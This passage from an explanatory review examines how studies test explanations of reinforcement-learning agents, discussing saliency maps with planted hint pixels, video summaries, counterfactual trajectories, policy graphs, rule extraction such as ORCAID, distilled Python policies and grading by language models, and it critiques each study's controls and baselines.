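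The survey itself may have caused some of the errors. Several participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and Towers and colleagues say they would add attention checks next time. The answer key may also be wrong, because it lists the agents' training goals, and the agents may have learned different ones, as the CoinRun agents did. Scoring each agent under all four reward functions before the survey would show whether its behaviour matches its listed goal.

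### Planting a cue

Researchers can also create a known answer by giving the agent a cue it should not need. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained networks to imitate an expert player of Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. They added a few pixels at the top of each screen to encode the expert's preferred action. Control agents saw the same kind of pixels with random values, so they had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds of agent scored at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

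The saliency maps differed clearly between the two kinds of agent. To find out whether this helped non-experts, Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
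| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After seeing the maps, 18 of the 26 students who chose an agent were right, up from 11 correct answers before. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. But everyone saw the maps second, after watching the same play once and answering questions about it. The control agents allow a fair comparison between networks, but there was no control group of students, such as one that watched the plain videos twice or saw random heatmaps the second time.

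The students' other answers suggest that the maps had an effect beyond giving them a second look. Without the maps, 67.7% had said that the hint-reading agent relied mainly on the ball, and with the maps the same percentage said that it relied mainly on the hint pixels.

This was an easy case for a saliency map. The hints were in a part of the screen where nothing else mattered, so a bright spot there had only one plausible meaning. Maps of the Pong agents that followed the opponent had no such clear sign, so the same students might have learned nothing from them. A harder test would put the hints in an object that a good player also needs to watch.

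### Choosing which moments to show

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, separated the effect of saliency maps from the effect of the footage they appear on. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and made two kinds of short video summary for each. One showed five randomly chosen moments of play, and the other showed five varied moments with a large action gap (the difference between the two highest Q-values). Half of the participants shown each kind of summary also saw saliency maps over the footage.

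The 133 participants had two tasks. In one, they chose the better player from each of three pairs of agents, and the researchers could check these choices against recorded game scores. In the other, they selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, and earned or lost points according to a key that two of the authors had written in advance.

| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Better player chosen | Points for objects |
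|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| Large action gap | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| Large action gap | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random moments without maps chose the better player with 54% accuracy, which is about chance. Showing moments with a large action gap raised accuracy to 70% (p = 0.014) and improved people's choice of objects. The maps made no significant difference to either task. Their most encouraging result was a rise in accuracy from 54% to 65% in choosing the better player (p = 0.062).

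With random moments, the maps may even have made participants' choice of objects worse. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement and report a p-value of 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.035 in a test for decline. Nobody had predicted a decline, and the study included many tests, so this could be chance. Participants who saw maps mentioned more often that the agent attends to the area around Pac-Man, which suggests that they had taken in the maps, but this didn't help them choose the better player.

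### When people do worse than chance

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a user test about how an agent would behave in situations outside its training. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a four-room grid, always starting in the same room, and it usually failed when it started elsewhere. Participants watched ten videos of one of three kinds: random recordings from the usual room, recordings from that room in which the agent was especially sure of its action, or counterfactual trajectories, in which a separate program first steered the agent to an unusual place and then let it continue on its own.

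In the first task, participants saw the agent in an unfamiliar room and picked its real continuation from three videos. Guessing gives 33.3%.

| Videos | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Agent sure of its action | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Participants who saw the counterfactual videos did significantly better than those who saw the other two kinds, but only about as well as guessing. The other participants did worse than guessing, and each group had only ten people. One of the wrong options showed a policy that always succeeds, and people who had only seen the agent succeed could easily have picked it. Frost and colleagues conclude that the other videos misled participants. But they also noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere, so people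 might have made the same mistake without seeing any videos. Only a comparison with a group that saw no videos could show whether the videos misled people or just failed to correct them.

In the second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given position, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Their accuracy should be compared with that of always answering "fail", not with 50%. The task used two policies, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, always answering "fail" would be right about 75% of the time, which is better than any group did. The same problem arises with the majority-action baseline for surrogates.

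### Building a second agent from the explanation

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. Researchers can instead build a second agent that chooses actions using only the explanation, and compare its behaviour with the original's. A test of this kind was introduced in 2021 for policy graphs. A policy graph reduces each state to a few statements, such as "holding an onion" and "the pot is full" in a cooking game, and records how often the agent took each action in recorded play when those statements were true. The second agent checks which statements are currently true and chooses actions with the recorded frequencies.

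If an agent built from a policy graph behaves differently from the original, the graph is missing something that matters. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and Vázquez-Salceda report that agents built this way closely mimic the originals in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked-AI. This shows that the graph's statements contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, but not that the original network uses that information. For example, a Pong graph that describes the ball's height could reproduce the play of an agent that actually follows the opponent. Testing both agents against the lazy enemy would reveal the difference.

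The comparison should also cover both actions and returns. Suppose two equally long paths lead around a wall, and the original agent goes left while its copy goes right. They get the same return, but an explanation of why the copy goes right would be wrong for the original.

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, provide real examples. ORCAID turns a network that controls a robot or vehicle into a short list of rules. Each rule applies in one region of the state space, with boundaries that can combine several variables, and gives the action as a linear formula. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared these rules with ordinary decision trees and with rules from an older program, Cubist. The action error below is the mean squared difference from the network's actions, in thousandths:

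| Task | Copy | Action error | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted double pendulum | ORCAID | 12 | 103% |
| Inverted double pendulum | Cubist | 12 | 69% |
| Inverted pendulum | ORCAID | 15 | 84% |
| Inverted pendulum | Decision tree | 7 | 85% |

On the double pendulum, two copies had the same average error but very different rewards, much like the surrogates on the moon-landing task. The Cubist figure varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 14 points. On the single pendulum, two copies earned about the same reward although one had twice the error of the other, so they would have seemed equally faithful judged by reward alone.

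### Programs that a person could work through

A perfect copy is no help if nobody can follow it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to measure this without people. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate large networks and wrote them out as plain Python programs, with every calculation on its own line. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees and very small neural networks. One of the linear programs drives a car that is too weak to climb straight out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

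left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. At x = −0.5 with a velocity of 0.01 to the right, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it pushes right. At the same place with the opposite velocity, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. From these two calculations, a reader can guess that the car builds up speed by pushing in the direction it is already moving.

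Kohler and colleagues used two stand-ins for this kind of effort. The time a computer takes to choose an action represents the work of calculating one decision, and the program's size in bytes represents the work of reading all of it. The two measures can give different rankings because a large decision tree is long to read, but each decision follows only one branch. Trees were easier than neural networks when measured by time, but a neural network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

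They count it in the method's favour that these results match both earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand, and the argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. This is weak validation, because two measures that disagree can support opposite opinions. Neither measure depends on whether the variables mean anything to the reader. Renaming "velocity" to "variable" would leave the program's running time and size unchanged but make the car's strategy much harder to spot. A direct test would be to give people the program and some new states, ask them for the next action, and compare their accuracy with that of always guessing the most common one.

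Small programs do not necessarily play worse. A decision tree gave the best combination of score and simplicity in Pong, and a small neural network did in a moon-landing task. No small program solved Seaquest, even with a list of objects as input. When a small program plays well enough to replace the network, its fidelity to the network no longer matters, because the program is then the policy people need to understand.

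### What a 2026 rubric asks for

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also had six language models grade the explanations, and left a survey of people for later work. The models scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. Some questions were about the reader, such as whether a person could trace a decision in a few intuitive steps or find the cause of a failure. Others were about the agent, such as whether the regions match physically meaningful situations. One was whether the explanation reveals bias, meaning that the agent systematically favours or avoids certain actions. An explanation scores 5 if it reveals any bias and gives insight into the cause, 3 if it reveals the source but not the cause, and 1 if it doesn't address bias.

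ORCAID's rules usually beat decision trees and Cubist, but less clearly on bias. When the rules were compared with decision trees on the inverted pendulum, all six grading models gave them 5 for human comprehensibility, but the average for bias was 3.5. Several of the 15 questions favor having few regions or few parameters, which ORCAID was designed to achieve, so the overall average partly counts the same advantage several times. ORCAID's rules were also always labeled "Model A", and swapping the labels would show whether the order affected the grades.

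The bias score has a more basic problem because the language models saw no record of what the network did. They read only a description of the task and the text of the two explanations, so they could judge whether an explanation seemed likely to reveal a bias, but not whether the network had a bias that the explanation missed.

Another of the paper's tests does check the rules against the agent's behaviour. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored rules along an axis, for example turning a rule for a swimming robot's left bend into one for its right bend, and used the mirrored rules to override the network's actions. If the return rises, the network has probably not learned the symmetry. For the swimmer, this exposed a weakness in 61% of trials and raised the return by up to 4.2%. Ordinary decision trees exposed a weakness in 56% of trials, so the test can succeed without an especially good explanation.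 Overriding the network with the original rules in other trials would show whether the mirroring caused the gain.

For bias, researchers could combine the rubric with a known answer, as in the tests with hidden goals and planted hints. They could train four kinds of target-seeking robots, which prefer the first, second or third slot in their list or have no preference, and confirm each preference by reordering the list. People or language models would then read the extracted rules and identify the kind of robot. If the four kinds were equally common, guessing would again be right 25% of the time.
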